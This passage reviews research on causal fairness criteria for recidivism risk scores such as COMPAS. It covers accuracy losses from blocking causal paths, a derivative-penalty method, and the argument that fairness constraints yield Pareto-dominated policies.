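Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, estimate how much accuracy a predictor loses for each path it blocks. They train a neural network for each of the eight combinations of blocked direct, indirect and spurious effects. Blocked effects must be zero, and the others must match the effects on recorded recidivism. They penalise violations during training and look for the smallest penalty that makes the network pass statistical tests on separate data.

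The accuracy lost by blocking each path depends on the order of blocking, so the reported losses are Shapley averages over all six orders. Accuracy is measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with a new arrest above a randomly chosen person without one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Blocked effect | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
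| Direct | Negligible | – |
| Indirect | About 12% | 5 points |
| Spurious | About 6% | 3 points |

Blocking the direct path has a negligible effect on accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that race has no clear direct effect on recorded recidivism. Given this result, the loss of almost four points that Nabi and Shpitser found after deleting race seems surprisingly large. Blocking the indirect path reduces accuracy the most because the prior record is one of the best predictors of a new arrest.

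Plečko and Bareinboim divide the reduction in the gap by the loss of accuracy and conclude that blocking the spurious path reduces the gap most for each unit of accuracy lost. With the rounded figures, the ratio is 0.5 for the spurious path and about 0.4 for the indirect one. These ratios are too close for the ranking to be a strong reason to choose one path over the other. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a path is unfair, and a county might consider age a legitimate basis for a score even if it could remove age with little loss of accuracy.

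The loss from blocking the indirect path may also depend on the method. In their linear example, a predictor that blocks both the direct and the indirect path gives everyone the same prediction. Applied to salaries, this predictor ignores performance entirely, including differences among women that are unrelated to gender. A counterfactually fair predictor would keep those differences through U_W. The neural networks for COMPAS are more flexible than the linear predictor, but they may still discard information that another method could use.

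*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, published in May 2026, presents a method for protected attributes that take many values, such as age. A derivative measures how quickly a prediction changes as one input changes. The researchers train an ordinary neural network, then retrain it with one penalty for responding to the forbidden inputs and another for changing its response to the allowed ones.

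The COMPAS analysis blocked the direct effects of race, sex and age but allowed effects through prior offences and charge degree. It included only black and white defendants and was repeated on 1,000 resamples. The last two columns of the table measure violations, so lower values are better.

| Predictor of recidivism | Accuracy | AUROC | Forbidden influence left | Change to allowed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
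| Unrestricted | 69% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty on forbidden influence only | 64% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Both penalties, weaker on allowed influence | 65% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Both penalties, equal | 66% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Protected attributes set to typical values | 63% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

All four restricted predictors lose about the same amount of accuracy, and their confidence intervals overlap. They differ far more in how much they distort the allowed paths. Protecting those paths reduced the distortion from 0.38 to 0.05 and left only a little forbidden influence. Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from age, a strong predictor of re-arrest, rather than from race. Blocking the direct path from race barely reduced accuracy in the previous study.

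The new method also has a limitation, because race has only two values in these data. A network's predictions can barely respond to small changes around each value and still differ between the two. With equal penalties, the derivative measure for race fell from 0.32 to 0.02, while the difference in predictions between the two races fell only from 0.29 to 0.08. The researchers advise penalising that difference directly if it is what matters.

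The study also proves that a predictor can fully satisfy both goals only if the forbidden and allowed inputs do not interact. In the invented county with an interaction, a long record raises the chance of a high-risk rating by 40 percentage points for white defendants and 50 for black defendants. A predictor that ignores race must use one figure for everyone, so it cannot reproduce both effects.

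### The objection from Nilforoshan and colleagues

The fairness criteria discussed so far make risk scores less accurate, which a county might accept for the sake of the group it wants to protect. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that these criteria usually leave that group worse off too. They prove that, for many causal fairness criteria, policies that meet the criterion are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every stakeholder would prefer the same alternative policy.

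The main example is a simulated college with 100,000 applicants. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence preparation and test scores. The stakeholders all want more graduates and differ only in how much weight, if any, they give to diversity. For each fairness criterion tested, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy chosen under that criterion. Under counterfactual fairness, the best permitted policy was a lottery that ignored test scores.

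A lottery can hurt everyone. Suppose a county has 100 white and 100 black defendants and can release 100 of them. Sixty of the white defendants and 40 of the black defendants are low-risk. If released, 10 percent of low-risk defendants and 50 percent of high-risk defendants would be re-arrested.

| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants released | 50 | 49, all low risk |
| Black defendants released | 50 | 51, including all 40 at low risk |
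| Expected re-arrests | 30 | About 14 |

The alternative releases more black defendants and halves the number of re-arrests, so people who care about equal release and people who care about crime should both prefer it.

The reason counterfactual fairness can require a lottery is easiest to see with release decisions based on race and prior offences:

1. Find the defendants with the highest chance of release, say black defendants with no prior offences.
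2. Suppose that, had they been white, they might have had any number of prior offences. The criterion requires their average chance of release across these possibilities to equal their actual chance.
3. None of the possibilities has a higher chance, so the average can be that high only if all of them have the same chance. Every white defendant therefore has it.
4. Every black defendant would have had this chance if white, so every black defendant must have it too.

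If the data include a variable that race does not influence, decisions can depend on that variable alone. In Broward County, a score built this way could use age and sex but no information about offences.

### Conditions and replies

The lottery result requires that changing a person's race could lead to any value of the other variables. It doesn't hold if race shifts everyone's record by the same amount. In the first invented model, where the shift is two offences, a county could satisfy counterfactual fairness by detaining black defendants with more than four prior offences and white defendants with more than two. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. A counterfactually fair rule can therefore still use the record, but only under the strong assumptions that make the causal model's equations hard to defend.

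The lottery result also does not cover criteria that compare averages over broader groups, as Nabi and Shpitser's does. The more general theorem usually does, and it has these conditions:

- Stakeholders agree on which people are worth selecting and on how to rank them within each racial group. They may disagree about the balance between groups.
- The number of places is limited.
- The value of selecting a person varies smoothly, without large clusters of people who have exactly the same value.
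- For criteria about paths, the characteristics used to compare people take a limited number of values, at least two of which occur in every group.

Even then, the theorem holds for "almost every" distribution of people, so there can be exceptions. The general theorem does not cover one criterion, which requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that this criterion also leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including their college example.

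The third condition is doubtful for the Broward file, which records ages in years and offences as whole numbers. The first is more controversial. Someone who thinks arrest records overstate black defendants' offending may still rank people within each race by those records. But if policing also differs between neighbourhoods, two black defendants with the same risk of arrest may have offended at very different rates, and people who trust the records will rank them differently from people who do not.

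Silva makes a related argument that predicting a biased outcome as it stands can defeat the purpose of a fair algorithm, so a policy that improves that outcome is not necessarily better. This is a serious reply for COMPAS, where the measured benefit would be fewer recorded arrests, but it is weaker where stakeholders value the outcome itself.

Silva also stresses that counterfactual fairness applies to predictions, while decisions can serve other aims. A college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for disadvantaged students. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied decisions, and Silva admits that the original paper sometimes used the two words interchangeably. Even with this distinction, if a fair prediction uses only age and sex, a judge who relies on it cannot tell a defendant with no record from one with ten prior offences. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen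 out extreme cases and the fair one to rank the rest, which would restore some of that information but also some of the influence of race.

Silva is more concerned that a fair score for a business loan will not make the business any less likely to fail if customers are prejudiced against the applicant. Silva argues that institutions should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds that reduce what the applicant stands to lose. A released defendant in a heavily policed neighbourhood is in a similar position, since leaving the neighbourhood's influence out of the score does not make a new arrest less likely.

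Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose the policy with the best expected consequences, counting diversity as one of them. They acknowledge that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people value. It can also require a separate cutoff for each racial group. Someone who thinks a court should never treat two defendants with the same record differently because of race would reject that policy even if it led to fewer arrests and more releases. The theorem does not cover this view, because it assumes that policies are judged only by whom they select and what happens afterwards.
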